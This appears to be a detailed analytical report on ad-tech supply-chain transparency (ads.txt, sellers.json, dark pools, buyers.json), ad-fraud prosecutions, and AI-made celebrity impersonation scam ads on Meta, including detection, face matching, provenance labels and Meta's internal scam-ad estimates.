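Vekaria and colleagues examined 669 misinformation websites, chosen because many advertisers want to avoid them, and compared 251 of these with ordinary sites of similar popularity. Of the misinformation sites, 83 per cent listed at least one account that was missing from the exchange's own file, as did 65 per cent of the ordinary sites. A buyer that refused any site whose file had this fault would have excluded most of the sample.

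The researchers found about 79,000 pools, which are accounts that more than one site claimed to use. About 8,700 pools included a misinformation site, and 85 per cent of those contained sites with different owners, compared with 41 per cent of the other pools. A line in a file doesn't prove that a site used the account, because anyone can copy an account number. The team therefore loaded the misinformation sites and looked for the numbers in the ad traffic. This confirmed 297 pools across 38 exchanges. Google had issued the account numbers for 120 of these pools.

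Ads from 55 major brands, including Nike and Microsoft, appeared on the misinformation sites. More than half of the sites in dark pools carried such ads, compared with less than a third of the others. Pooling may not fully explain the difference, since a more popular site might both join more pools and attract more brands. The researchers wrote to all 55 brands, and 11 replied. Eight had neither known about the ads nor wanted them there, and four were paying for a brand-safety service that had failed to prevent them.

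A larger audit soon followed in *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), which Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues carried out before their crawl of fake articles. They visited more than 7 million websites and collected 456,971 ads.txt files. They counted only accounts marked DIRECT, which the publisher is supposed to control itself, and found 185,535 that appeared on more than one site. One account, belonging to the ad network 33Across, appeared on 42,412 sites. The researchers think resellers were telling their clients to list such accounts as their own.

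The team could identify the owners of only 3,981 sites because privacy settings hid who owned most domains. It confirmed almost 15,000 dark pools from those sites alone, so the real number is probably higher.

Papadogiannakis and colleagues say that earlier work had underestimated the problem by a factor of 15. This factor refers to the size of the pools, not the number of pools. The average pool with a fake news site was 15 times larger in their full crawl than among the 100,000 most popular sites, which is roughly the group that Vekaria and colleagues had studied. The averages that the two teams published, about 2,975 sites and 412 sites, differ by a factor of seven, and the teams defined a pool differently. Both support the conclusion that one account often stands for hundreds or thousands of sites.

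The sellers.json files were worse than the ads.txt files. Google's file had almost 1.3 million entries, and 76 per cent of them gave neither a name nor a domain. Google says this is because many account holders are individuals who registered under their own names. Other networks had published names without checking them. People had registered facebook.com as their own site at one network, and another network's file had more than 25 entries for youtube.com. The researchers also found 33 intermediaries that other networks had listed as publishers, and 37 seven months later. That label can make their ad slots more attractive to buyers who want to avoid middlemen.

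An exchange loses little by publishing an inaccurate sellers.json file, because it collects its fee either way and most buyers never check the file closely enough to complain.

### What happened when researchers complained

In *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Vulnerability Notifications in the Ad-Tech Supply Chain* (2024), Vekaria and colleagues next tested whether companies would fix dark pools if told about them. Their nine-month experiment covered about 1,700 publishers, 644 ad networks and 635 advertisers. They emailed the publishers first, then the networks, then the advertisers, to tell whose action had made a difference.

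In each round, a third of the companies received an email from the university, a third received one with the branding of the campaign group Check My Ads, and a third received nothing until the study ended. The emails included a report with up to 25 examples and suggestions for fixing them. About 80 per cent of recipients opened them, according to *Turning the Tide on Dark Pools?* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, but only 68 sent a reply that engaged with the content.

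Four or five weeks after each round, the researchers compared each company they had emailed with a similar one they had not. In the table, a negative change means that the problem shrank relative to the same problem at the matched company.

| Who got the email | What the researchers counted | Did better than their match | Average change relative to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishers | Problematic sites using the publisher's accounts | 54.0% | +2.9 |
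| Ad networks | Accounts the network had issued that were in dark pools | 81.6% | −0.7 |
| Ad networks | Accounts the network held elsewhere that were in dark pools | 76.9% | +3.2 |
| Advertisers | Accounts in dark pools at the network that delivered their ad | 72.6% | +0.7 |

Vekaria and colleagues conclude that the emails worked, especially on ad networks. The table supports this for ad networks' own accounts, but the evidence for everything else is less clear. Among publishers that got an email, 54 per cent did better than their match, which is weak evidence because around half would have done so by luck even if the emails had no effect. On average, these publishers ended up slightly worse off than their matches. Those that improved shed about 30 problematic sites each relative to their matches, so the rest must have gained about 42 each. With changes that large, the percentages alone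 are little help in judging whether the emails reduced dark pooling overall.

Ad networks responded best, probably because they issue the accounts and can change them without anyone's permission. Publishers often didn't know what to do. One admitted, "I've always just included whatever lines that [AdX] tell us to add." Another deleted the suspicious lines from its file but did not know how to contact the networks or the sites using its accounts.

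One network insisted that the report was wrong and that all the sites on its list were legitimate. Within hours, it had added a note to its sellers.json file saying it no longer worked with the misinformation publisher. The network could evidently have found the problem itself, but it had no reason to look until someone else did.

### Audits of spending, and two prosecutions

ISBA, which represents British advertisers, hired the accountancy firm PwC to trace their spending through the open-display chain. PwC's first report, in 2020, found that publishers received about half of what advertisers spent. PwC could not identify who received 15 per cent of all spending, or around a third of the money that did not reach publishers. Papadogiannakis and colleagues cite the same proportions as evidence that the chain is opaque. PwC could match only 12 per cent of the ad views in its sample from one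 end of the chain to the other, because the companies kept incompatible records and were slow to share them.

When PwC repeated the study for a 2023 report, the untraceable share had fallen to 3 per cent. Better records probably explain much of the drop, so it isn't evidence that the other 12 per cent had been stolen. Still, after advertisers asked where their money was going, companies that wanted their business accounted for more of it. Nobody has done the same for scam ads by tracing a victim's loss back to each company that earned a fee from the ad.

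Prosecutors can get records that auditors can't. In November 2018 American prosecutors charged eight people over Methbot and a later operation called 3ve. Methbot used rented servers to imitate people reading websites. 3ve was more sophisticated. Papadogiannakis and colleagues report that it used 1.7 million infected computers, 10,000 fake sites and more than 60,000 seller accounts, and cost businesses $29 million. The FBI took control of domains that 3ve relied on, which helped to shut it down. A jury convicted Methbot's leader, Aleksandr Zhukov, in 2021, and a judge sentenced him to ten years in prison.

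These cases removed two large operations and showed that ad fraud can lead to a long sentence. They also cast doubt on some of the industry's estimates. Prosecutors said that Methbot had cost advertisers more than $7 million over about two years. The security industry had estimated that it made $5 million a day, a rate at which it would have reached $7 million in less than two days. Prosecutors count only the losses they can support with evidence, so the true figure may be higher, but a gap this large is a reason to be careful with estimates from companies that sell protection.

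The prosecutions didn't change how exchanges approve accounts. Police caught only some of the eight defendants, and the intermediaries that had sold the fake slots were treated as victims or witnesses. A scam advertiser in a country that won't extradite could expect to be at least as safe as those defendants, especially if each victim loses too little for police to investigate.

### Certificates and bot filters

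Advertisers that can't inspect every seller can look for a certificate instead. The best-known certification program against ad fraud is run by the Trustworthy Accountability Group (TAG), an industry body that also assigns the optional company codes in ads.txt files. TAG certifies companies that follow its rules, which include filtering out fake traffic.

TAG has commissioned studies of its own certification scheme. The first, in 2017, reported that about 1.5 per cent of ad views were fraudulent when the companies in the chain were certified, compared with an industry figure of almost 9 per cent for display ads. The two figures came from different campaigns and were measured differently, and companies that seek a certificate may have been more careful to begin with. The results also depend on detection software, so any bot the software missed was counted as a person.

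A test in 2025 suggested that this last problem is serious. Adalytics, a firm that audits ad placements, reported that big brands' ads had repeatedly gone to bots that weren't hiding, including some that identified themselves as bots, even though the advertisers or their suppliers were using filters from DoubleVerify, Integral Ad Science or Human Security. DoubleVerify called the findings misleading and sued Adalytics for defamation. It said that it removes many such views from the count afterwards, so advertisers don't pay for them. Even if DoubleVerify is right, this remedy works only for ad fraud, because correcting the count doesn't help a person who has already watched a deepfake.

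In Britain, IAB UK certifies intermediaries, agencies and media owners under its Gold Standard. The requirements include filtering ad slots and working closely with the businesses on either side in the chain. Ofcom, which draws on the scheme in its draft rules, lists reducing ad fraud and increasing transparency among the scheme's main aims. A company could therefore meet the standard by making sure that real people see its customers' ads, even if one of those customers is a scammer.

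The ASA's pilot for intermediaries and platforms dealt more directly with bad ads. Participating companies agreed to a set of principles and told the ASA how they were applying them. According to Ofcom, the pilot found that companies had improved how they handled reports and removed ads that broke the British advertising code, and some had set up new reporting channels. These changes are useful, but the companies had volunteered and supplied much of the information themselves. Faster removal after a report also doesn't protect people who see a scam ad before it is reported.

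### Files that would identify buyers

The files described so far all identify sellers, so a publisher that finds a deepfake ad on its site can't use them to discover who paid for it. In 2021, IAB Tech Lab proposed two standards to fill this gap, buyers.json and DemandChain. Index Exchange's *Combatting Malvertising with Buyers.json and DemandChain* describes them as mirror images of sellers.json and the SupplyChain object.

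A buying platform uses a buyers.json file to list the buyers it represents. Each entry gives the buyer's identifier and name and states whether it is an advertiser or an intermediary, according to PR Newswire's *AdTech Industry Unites In Support Of buyers.json*, which announces a petition supporting the standard. The DemandChain object travels with the bid and lists every company involved in buying that ad slot.

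Suppose the David Attenborough deepfake reaches a news site whose partners use both standards. The DemandChain object shows that the bid came from buyer 77 at a DSP, and the DSP's buyers.json file identifies buyer 77 as an agency. If the agency also discloses its clients, the publisher can find out which company supplied the video. It can then ask all its SSPs to block every ad from that company instead of only this one.

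A common record of buyers would be an improvement. The Drum's *Buyers.json* explains that bad advertisers have been able to move to another DSP whenever they were caught. With a common record, a publisher could recognise the same buyer at a different DSP, and an SSP could see which DSPs keep accepting that buyer. IAB Europe presented the standards as a way to find the source of malvertising attacks, but they would work equally well for scam ads that contain no malware.

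There is little evidence that companies have adopted buyers.json or the DemandChain object. Publishers had to petition for buyers.json, and the DemandChain object works only if the other companies in the chain cooperate. Nobody seems to have published a count of buyers.json files to compare with the large crawls of ads.txt. In 2026, Ofcom described the trouble services have identifying advertisers, and they would have much less of it if both standards were in general use.

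### Could disclosure work when the buyer is the fraudster?

Ads.txt worked best when its records were complete, software checked them before every purchase, and a missing line cost the publisher money. Sellers.json had a similar design but lacked most of these advantages. Exchanges left out some names, few people checked the names that were listed, and exchanges earned fees on pooled slots just as they did on any others.

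Complete records would be harder to get for scam ads, because the scammers would supply the information about themselves. A buyers.json file might show a shell company, a stolen account or an agency that won't name its client. DSPs could also argue, as Google does about sellers, that small advertisers have a right to privacy. Even a false name would be useful if it let a publisher connect 50 scam ads to one account. The publisher could then block them all at once, and the scammer would have to open or buy another account, but only after someone had recognised the first ad as a scam.

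A buyers.json check would also prove less than an ads.txt check. The newspaper's ads.txt file is convincing because only the newspaper could have put it on its website. A buyers.json file comes from the DSP, which passes on what its customer claimed. The file can show that buyer 77 has an account, but not that David Attenborough agreed to appear in buyer 77's video.

A closer equivalent of ads.txt would be a list published by the person or organisation shown in the ad. A bank could list the advertising accounts that may use its name, and a DSP could reject ads from other accounts that use it. This might work for banks and large brands, which have well-known websites and a limited number of agencies. It would be less practical for celebrities and useless for invented experts. The DSP would also need to detect that the bank appears in the ad. Software can read a spoofed domain such as "cnn.com"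 in the bid request, but a scammer can put the bank's logo in a video and leave its name out of every field.

The biggest difference between ad fraud and scam ads is that a scam ad costs the companies in the chain nothing. An advertiser can refuse to pay for a fake slot, but a scammer's payment is valid. An SSP that rejected every bid from an undisclosed buyer would immediately lose income to rivals that accepted those bids.

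Publishers have some reason to care, because readers blame them for bad ads and malvertising can drive people away from a site. That is why publishers campaigned for buyers.json. Honest advertisers might also object to appearing beside scams, though few of those in Ofcom's research chose platforms on that basis. These pressures are weaker than the pressure of a lost sale, but the history of ads.txt suggests that one large company could strengthen them considerably. If Google refused bids from undisclosed buyers on its exchange by default, DSPs would have to publish the records or lose access to a great many slots. Google would give up revenue by doing this, whereas its ads.txt rule protected the advertisers who pay it.

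Public files would make the least difference on social networks, which already know which account bought each ad. Outsiders audited the open chain by downloading a few million text files. They can't audit a platform's checks on its advertisers' accounts that way, so they have to study the ads that get through.

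## Observations of AI-made impersonation ads

Outsiders studying scam ads on a social network usually start with its ad library, a public, searchable archive of ads the platform has run. Researchers have found many thousands of scam ads in Meta's library, including videos in which politicians appear to promise free money. These studies show that Meta sold the ads, but they reveal less about AI because they mostly counted scams and rarely separated AI-made ads from the rest.

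### What AI makes cheaper

To fake an endorsement, a scammer can take a real video of a celebrity and replace the speech. Voice-cloning software reads a new script in the celebrity's voice, and lip-sync software adjusts the mouth to match. According to *What I See is What I Hear* (Pasternak, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026), such tools need a short recording to clone a voice, one photo to swap a face, and a few minutes of footage to alter someone's lips. All of this material already exists for anyone who appears regularly on television. A well-known fake of Barack Obama took about 56 hours to process in 2018, but a consumer graphics card can now produce comparable video in minutes, according to *Explaining deepfake* (Rijo, 2026).

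Studies of scam ads offer little evidence that scammers are making more versions of each ad or using more languages, though both are reasonable to expect, since another script or translation costs very little once a scammer has the voice. Most of the studies cover a single country, so they can't show how often scammers translate their ads. Some scammers don't vary their ads at all. The Tech Transparency Project's *Meta Awash in Deepfake Scam Ads* describes an advertiser that ran 59 identical copies of one video on Facebook and Instagram. Meta removed more than three-quarters of them and left the rest up. Scammers have little need for AI to disguise their ads if exact copies of a rejected ad still get through.

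AI can also help fill the pages behind an ad. Ofcom describes how Quantum AI, the scheme that took Balaram's money, supported its deepfakes with cloned websites, invented news articles and synthetic testimonials. During Canada's 2025 election campaign, Lavigne, Abrahams and colleagues found more than 40 Facebook pages with AI-generated ads that posed as news reports (*Social Media Platforms Host and Profit from Scams Using AI*, 2025). Meta blocks news in Canada, so it could have caught many of these ads by looking for ones that resembled news, without testing for AI.

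How much extra fraud AI has caused is harder to establish. Winters (2026) told a US Senate committee that scam losses had "absolutely exploded" since generative AI came on the market. The timing suggests that AI may have contributed, but those losses are from scams of all kinds, presumably including many that involved neither AI nor an ad.

### Counts from Meta's ad library

*Deep Faked Political Ads*, a report by the media research firm Fenimore Harper, counted 143 deepfake ads on Meta's platforms in the month to 8 January 2024. The firm's next count, *43% of Meta Ads about Starmer Contain Harmful Disinformation*, covered the month after the British general election of July 2024. It found 595 ads that mentioned the new prime minister, Keir Starmer, and classed 259 of them as financial disinformation. The fake ads promoted a crypto platform called Immediate Edge. People who checked it on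 Google had to scroll past several paragraphs of promotion before they reached reviews that exposed the scam.

The 43 per cent figure is the share of ads about one politician that contained disinformation, not specifically deepfakes, in a month when the parties had just finished campaigning. Others have since described the finding more strongly. The OECD's *Deepfake Scam Uses AI to Impersonate UK Leaders for Crypto Fraud* (2024) refers to more than 250 ads with deepfakes of Starmer and Prince William, and Which? wrote that 43 per cent of the ads about Starmer were "fakes". Both descriptions may be right, but neither the OECD nor Which? made its own count.

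Fenimore Harper estimated that the ads reached up to 891,834 people. It based this on the top of the view range Meta gave for each ad, so the figure may count the same person several times. The scammers spent at most £21,053, according to The Independent, or about £81 per ad.

The Tech Transparency Project (TTP), an American research group, looked at much larger spenders. It downloaded Meta's lists of the top spenders on political ads for four periods ending on 1 July 2025 and examined the first 15 pages of each. TTP classed an advertiser as a scammer if it met at least two of five criteria, such as offering a government benefit that fact-checkers had exposed as fake, or having had ads removed under Meta's rule against deceptive practices. It identified 63 scam advertisers, which had spent $49 million and run more than 150,600 political ads. Meta had removed ads from all 63 within the previous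 year, yet 30 were still advertising at the end of September.

None of the five criteria concerned AI, so the $49 million does not measure spending on deepfakes. Some of the advertisers did use them. Relief Eligibility Center, which spent $141,368 on ads in 90 days, ran a deepfake video in which Donald Trump appeared to promise every American $5,000. But two others spent far more in the same period on ads that, as TTP describes them, could be made without deepfakes. Hannah Grace spent over $600,000, and one of its ads was a woman's voice over pictures of Trump. Senior Health Daily USA, which ran the 59 identical copies, spent $705,366 and used a picture of Trump with a voiceover.

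In 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, published a study of scams aimed at people on Medicare, the American health insurance programme mainly for people over 65. The technology columnist Kurt Knutsson reports that CCDH reviewed more than 90,000 ads and identified the 30 scam advertisers that had spent the most. Together they had run 42,984 ads. Their ads received 215 million views in the year to 11 March 2026, nearly six times as many as in all earlier years on record. CCDH estimates that Meta earned $14.3 million from these advertisers, most of it in that year.

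CCDH counted an ad as a scam if it promised extra Medicare benefits and used deceptive tactics, such as an AI-generated celebrity endorsement or a made-up deadline, so an ad could qualify without any AI. As in TTP's study, Meta let some copies of rejected ads run. It rejected 48 of 86 ads with identical content and allowed the other 38. Meta replied that it had removed over 159 million scam ads in the previous year, 92 per cent of them before anyone reported them. Ads removed before a report may still have been seen, and CCDH found that the ads Meta removed in its sample had already received 72 million views.

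Some people who clicked on these ads ended up in Medicare plans with worse coverage than they already had, according to the Miami Herald's *Medicare Scam Ads Earned Meta Millions on Facebook*. This harm is less obvious than theft, and they might never have realised that the ad had left them worse off.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Grandma got her gun* (2026) describes more than 20 pages that spent over $3.1 million on ads for a "national concealed carry permit", a gun permit that does not exist. The ads used AI-generated images and cloned voices "in some cases" to impersonate police officers, celebrities and elected officials.

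Politicians feature so heavily in this research partly because Meta stores political ads for seven years, while ordinary commercial ads often disappear from its ad library when Meta removes them. For some scam ads, the Social Media Lab's *The Hidden Game* relies solely on screenshots its researchers took. An ad in which David Attenborough promotes a crypto platform could also disappear from the library, and outsiders would then be unable to count it.

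According to Ofcom, the security company Gen Digital analysed 14.5 million ads over 23 days while they were still running on Meta's platforms in the EU and the UK. Gen Digital classed an ad as a scam if its link led to websites associated with fraud or malware. Ten advertisers accounted for 56 per cent of the scam ads. Checking links can catch scams that feature nobody famous, but it doesn't show which ads were AI-made.

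### How investigators recognised AI

The evidence was strongest when investigators could find the original footage. TTP matched the Trump video to a speech he gave in the White House Rose Garden on 2 April 2025, and a transcript showed that he had said something else. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Doctored footage and hijacked accounts* (2024) traced a fake Starmer video to a speech about energy he gave in Scotland. Such a comparison proves that someone changed the words. An impressionist could in theory have dubbed the new words, but cloning the voice would be easier.

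Nobody could do this by hand for 150,000 ads, and people make mistakes when they judge a clip only by watching it. Pasternak and colleagues showed 30 clips each to 80 people, who knew that some would be fake. The 31 hearing participants judged 88 per cent of the clips correctly but called 11 per cent of the genuine ones fake. Deaf and hard-of-hearing participants called 30 per cent of the genuine clips fake. When only the sound was fake, deaf participants without cochlear implants recognised 41 per cent of the fakes, so a cloned voice over real footage would be especially hard for them to spot.

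These errors make surveys hard to interpret. In Ofcom research published in 2024, 43 per cent of British internet users aged 16 or over said they had encountered a deepfake in the past six months, and 45 per cent of those said they had seen one in a scam ad. Some respondents probably mistook a real video for a fake, and others must have missed convincing fakes.

Incident records add little independent evidence. The OECD's summary of the Starmer ads is AI-generated. The AI Incident Database's *Meta Awash in Deepfake Scam Ads* (2025) reproduces TTP's report under a heading that describes the deepfakes as "purportedly" AI-generated.

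The two largest counts, by TTP and CCDH, do not show what share of scam ads are AI-made. As a rough indication, about 6 per cent of the alerts the ASA sent in 2025 concerned deepfake videos. That figure excludes AI-made photos and text and depends on what people notice and report, so the real share could be much higher.

### Cloaking, and ads that change after approval

Cloaking works because the scammer controls the server behind the ad's link. When someone opens the link, the server checks for signs of who is visiting and chooses which page to show. A reviewer who looks only at the ad itself never sees any of these pages, and one who follows the link may see only the harmless one.

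Scammers can also change the ad itself. The Social Media Lab describes "chameleon ads", which show innocent content until the platform approves them. The scammer then swaps in the scam content, runs it briefly and changes it back, so that a reviewer responding to a complaint finds nothing wrong. One such ad had six versions, four with running shoes and two with Canadian politicians. Meta's ad library listed it as active from 14 March 2025, but it had run for only 22 hours in total.

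The researchers saw the six versions in Meta's own library, so Meta had a record of the swap and could have shown its reviewers every version instead of only the current one. Meta has no such record of a cloaked landing page, which sits on someone else's server. To find the real page, a platform has to open the link repeatedly, both before and after approval, from connections that look like those of ordinary users. A link that shows visitors very different pages is worth investigating, although legitimate websites also vary their pages by country or device.

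Rijo reports that in February 2026 Meta sued advertisers in Brazil, China and Vietnam that had combined fake celebrity images with cloaking.

### Detecting synthetic media

Synthetic media detectors look for traces of editing or generation, such as unnatural flicker between frames or a mouth that doesn't quite match the sound. In *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026) explain that high scores on standard tests can be misleading because newer generators leave fewer of these traces and platforms compress videos in ways that erase others. A 2025 study that Rijo cites tested three commercial detectors, and none reliably separated fake footage from real.

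Ho and colleagues also argue that even a perfect detector might not prevent deception. They are discussing live calls, where a warning can come after the victim has already paid. An advertising platform has more time, because it can hold an ad until someone has checked it. Its difficulty is deciding what to do when a detector flags an ad as AI-made, since so many honest advertisers now use AI.

*Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026) describes a study by Resemble AI, which sells detection software. The company searched Meta's ad library for 509 companies in September 2026 and scanned 37,768 images and videos. Its detector flagged 8.9 per cent as AI-generated or manipulated, and 70 per cent of the flagged files looked like real photos or footage. Most of the files came from the companies' own pages.

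Resemble says its rates are minimums because it didn't check the audio in most of the ads. They would be minimums only if the detector never flagged a genuine file. If it wrongly flagged 2 per cent of genuine files, about 700 of its 3,379 detections would be mistakes.

To illustrate what such a detector would mean for a platform's reviewers, suppose the platform receives a million new ads, of which 1,000 are AI-made impersonation scams and the rest are honest. Suppose also that 9 per cent of the honest ads contain AI-made media, and that the detector catches 90 per cent of AI-made media and wrongly flags 2 per cent of everything else.

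| Ads | Number | Flagged by this detector | Flagged by a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made impersonation scams | 1,000 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Honest ads with AI-made media | 89,910 | 80,919 | 89,910 |
| Honest ads without AI-made media | 909,090 | 18,182 | 0 |
| Honest ads flagged for each scam caught | | about 110 | about 90 |

A better detector would barely help, because most of the honest ads it flags do contain AI-made media. The ratio of honest ads to scams among those flagged depends more on how common the scams are. With 10,000 scams in the million ads, the imperfect detector would flag about 11 honest ads for each scam, which might be manageable for a platform with many reviewers.

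### Whether the person agreed

The useful test for an impersonation ad is whether the person shown agreed to appear in it. Synthetic ads can be honest, as when a singer licenses an AI copy of her voice for a car ad, or a shop adds an AI-generated beach to a photograph of real sandals. But a scammer can put a genuine clip of Martin Lewis above a link to a fake trading site, and even a perfect detector of AI-generated media would pass that ad.

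Google's policy requires advertisers to have documented permission before they use a public figure's name, image or voice to suggest an endorsement. Google permanently suspended more than 700,000 advertiser accounts under the policy, according to its ads safety report for 2024, which Rijo cites.

A platform has to know who is in an ad before it can ask about permission. Meta uses face matching to compare the faces in an ad with those of public figures whom scammers often imitate. Rijo reports that the system protects more than 500,000 people and more than doubled the detection of fraudulent ads in Meta's tests. Without knowing how many ads Meta caught before, it's impossible to tell how many it still misses. The result also doesn't show how often the system stopped honest ads.

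Face matching has an advantage over a deepfake detector because it works equally well on real and synthetic footage. It also gives reviewers fewer honest ads to check. Suppose, for illustration, that all 1,000 scams in the example and 0.5 per cent of the honest ads show protected people. If the system recognises 90 per cent of these faces and never matches a face to the wrong person, it would pick out 900 scams and about 4,500 honest ads, or five honest ads for each scam instead of 110.

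Ofcom showed survey participants a fake ad featuring a public figure who has repeatedly said that he doesn't do ads. Almost a quarter thought it was genuine, and another 18 per cent weren't sure. A platform could reject any ad that shows him, or anyone else who doesn't do ads, on a face match alone. For celebrities who do appear in ads, it would also need an authority check to establish whether the account holder acts for the person shown.

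Face matching can't protect people who aren't on the list, and it doesn't work when the person in the ad is invented. One of the gun permit ads featured a "Grandmother Mary Johnson", and many health scams use invented doctors. These ads have no real person whose permission the platform could check, so it has to check the claim or the advertiser instead.

### Provenance marks and labels

Another approach is to attach information about an image's or video's origin to the file. The best-known standard is C2PA, whose "content credentials" can record which camera or AI tool produced a file and any later edits. Ho and colleagues point out that re-encoding a file or recording the screen can remove this information, and that it shows where the file came from but not what anyone intended to do with it. A deepfake could therefore carry an accurate record of the AI tool that made it.

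The marks are also rare in advertising. Resemble checked 971 of the files in its study and found provenance data in none of them. A platform that treated a missing mark as suspicious would now have to suspect almost every advertiser. If most honest advertisers adopted the marks, a missing mark would be more informative, but it would still not show whether the person in the ad had agreed to appear in it.

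Some laws now require advertisers to disclose certain uses of AI. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which includes a duty to disclose deepfakes, has applied since 2 August 2026, and a New York law on synthetic performers in ads has applied since 9 June. Rijo notes that both place most of the duty on whoever makes or uses the ad, rather than the platform that carries it. Resemble collected its sample after both dates, and only two of the 3,379 flagged files mentioned AI in the ad's text. The other advertisers didn't necessarily break these laws, since an AI-generated beach, for example, is neither a performer nor a deepfake.

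Scammers have even less reason to comply with a labeling duty, since they are already willing to commit fraud. Meta already required political advertisers to disclose digitally altered footage of real people, and TTP found no such disclosure in the scam ads it examined. The duty may still help viewers of honest ads, and it could give a regulator a simple violation to prove when it can identify the advertiser but can't yet prove the fraud.

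### Synthetic media as a warning sign

Defenders of detection can reply that a warning sign doesn't have to be proof. Ofcom lists the use of generative AI among the characteristics that can indicate a fraudulent ad, but accepts that honest ads may share them. Banks similarly look more closely at unusual payments without assuming they are all fraudulent.

AI use in an ad is evidence of fraud only if AI is more common in scam ads than in honest ones. If half of all scam ads were AI-made, compared with 9 per cent of honest ads, learning that an ad was AI-made would multiply the odds of fraud by more than five. If only 6 per cent of scam ads were AI-made, as the ASA's alerts might suggest, it would lower them by about a third. The 6 per cent figure is probably too low because the ASA counted only deepfake videos, but the actual share is unknown.

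AI-made media is a more useful sign of a scam when combined with other signs. In the face-matching example, the system picked out 900 scams and about 4,500 honest ads. If only 5 per cent of those honest ads contained AI-made media, running the same imperfect detector on the matched ads would leave about 810 scams and 290 honest ads, or nearly three scams for every honest ad. Most celebrities who endorse a product can still be filmed in person, so an ad showing an AI-made version of one deserves a closer look.

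The advertiser's account can provide further signs of a scam. In 2024 ProPublica found that more than 300 misleading ads had run from the page of a weather forecaster who had lost control of it. Which? found a crypto scam whose advertiser had last posted in 2021. A platform should easily spot a weather page that suddenly promotes investments with an AI-generated video of a politician, if it considers the page and the video together.

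Platforms that offer advertisers their own AI tools could also record which ads come from those tools, and wouldn't need a detector for them. (Ofcom proposes that they test the tools for misuse.)

A platform should not treat real footage as evidence that an ad is honest. If it did, scammers could switch to genuine clips with false captions, which cost even less to make than deepfakes. Detecting AI-made media is safer as a way to decide which ads to review first. How well this would work depends on how common AI-made media is in the scam ads platforms catch and in the ads they approve, and platforms are in the best position to measure both.

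## Internal documents and undercover ad purchases

Meta estimates how many scam ads it shows and how much it earns from them. Some of these estimates became public in 2025, when Reuters reported on internal documents that Meta's finance, lobbying, engineering and safety staff had written over the previous four years. Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham won a Pulitzer Prize for their reporting on Meta, and the Pulitzer Prizes website carries the corrected articles.

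The estimates Reuters describes don't separate AI-made ads from other scams. But Meta applies its rules on suspected fraudsters whether or not they use AI, so the rules affect how long someone can keep advertising with a deepfake of David Attenborough. The table lists the main findings with replies from Meta spokesperson Andy Stone.

| What Reuters found in the documents | What Meta replied |
|---|---|
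| In late 2024 Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1% of its 2024 revenue, or about $16 billion. | The estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" and counted many legitimate ads. The true figure was lower, but Stone declined to give it. |
| Meta showed users about 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, and earned about $7 billion a year from them. | The documents give "a selective view". User reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. |
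| Meta banned advertisers only if its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud, and charged likely scammers below that level more. | The higher price was meant to make suspects less competitive. In tests, scam reports fell and so, slightly, did ad revenue. |
| In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost more than 0.15% of revenue, about $135 million. | The figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. |
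| Meta's leaders decided to act on advertiser vetting only when regulation was imminent. | That is not the company's policy. |

The $16 billion figure includes ads for illegal casinos and banned medical products, while the $7 billion figure covers only scam ads with clear signs of fraud. The 15 billion is the number of times Meta showed such ads, not the number of different ads. Together with the $7 billion, it implies that Meta earned about $1.30 for every thousand showings.

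Stone's objection to the 10.1 per cent figure is plausible, since a broad estimate of rule-breaking ads could easily include honest ones. But Meta hasn't published a better figure, and its executives used this one to set targets. They planned to reduce the share to 7.3 per cent by the end of 2025, 6 per cent by the end of 2026 and 5.8 per cent in 2027.

Reuters chose which passages to quote, so the material it left out could be more favourable to Meta. It reported some evidence in Meta's favour, including a goal of cutting scam ads by as much as half in certain markets. The fall in user reports is also encouraging, though people may stop reporting scams if nothing happens when they do. In 2023 Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96 per cent of valid reports about fraudsters' messages.

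### The 95 per cent threshold

Whether Meta should wait for 95 per cent certainty before banning an advertiser depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Let W be the harm from banning an honest advertiser, F the harm from leaving a fraudster active, and p the probability that the advertiser is a fraudster. A ban is the better choice when p × F is greater than (1 − p) × W, which means when p is greater than W / (W + F). This threshold is 0.95 only if banning an honest advertiser does 19 times as much harm as leaving a fraudster active.

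The threshold is therefore optimal if banning one honest advertiser is as bad as leaving 19 fraudsters active. Someone who thought the two mistakes equally bad would ban any advertiser whose chance of being a fraudster was above 50 per cent. Suppose Meta's systems give each of 100 advertisers a 90 per cent chance of being a fraudster. If the scores are accurate, Meta leaves about 90 fraudsters active to spare about ten honest businesses.

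Reuters does not report how Meta chose the 95 per cent threshold, and perhaps nobody at Meta did this calculation. The result also depends on whose losses count. Suppose a wrongful ban costs an honest shop and Meta a combined $5,000, while an active fraudster takes $20,000 from victims before Meta removes it. If everyone's losses count equally, Meta should ban any advertiser with more than a 20 per cent chance of being a fraudster.

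In purely financial terms, any ban loses Meta revenue, whether or not the advertiser is a fraudster. Meta would therefore have a financial reason to ban a fraudster only if the expected fines, lost trust and other costs exceeded what the fraudster paid for ads. A 95 per cent threshold suggests that Meta gave some weight to these costs or to the harm to victims, but far less than it gave to mistaken bans.

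According to Reuters, a small advertiser needed at least eight flags for financial fraud before Meta blocked it, while some "High Value Accounts" collected more than 500 strikes and stayed active. Some caution is reasonable, because innocent advertisers deserve some protection from automated decisions, and a wrongful ban could ruin a small business that finds most of its customers on Facebook. But this doesn't explain why Meta was most lenient with its biggest customers. Losing one would cost Meta more revenue, but a big advertiser that commits fraud also reaches more victims.

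Better detection can reduce both kinds of mistake. VPNCentral's *Google says Gemini helped block 8.3 billion bad ads in 2025* reports that Google suspended 24.9 million accounts in 2025 and credits its AI model Gemini with cutting wrongful suspensions of advertisers by 80 per cent that year. The number of honest advertisers Google still suspends can't be worked out from that percentage.

A platform could also pause an advertiser's campaigns until someone checks the landing page or the advertiser proves its identity. An honest business would lose a few days of advertising instead of its account, so the platform could pause campaigns at a much lower probability of fraud than it would require for a ban.

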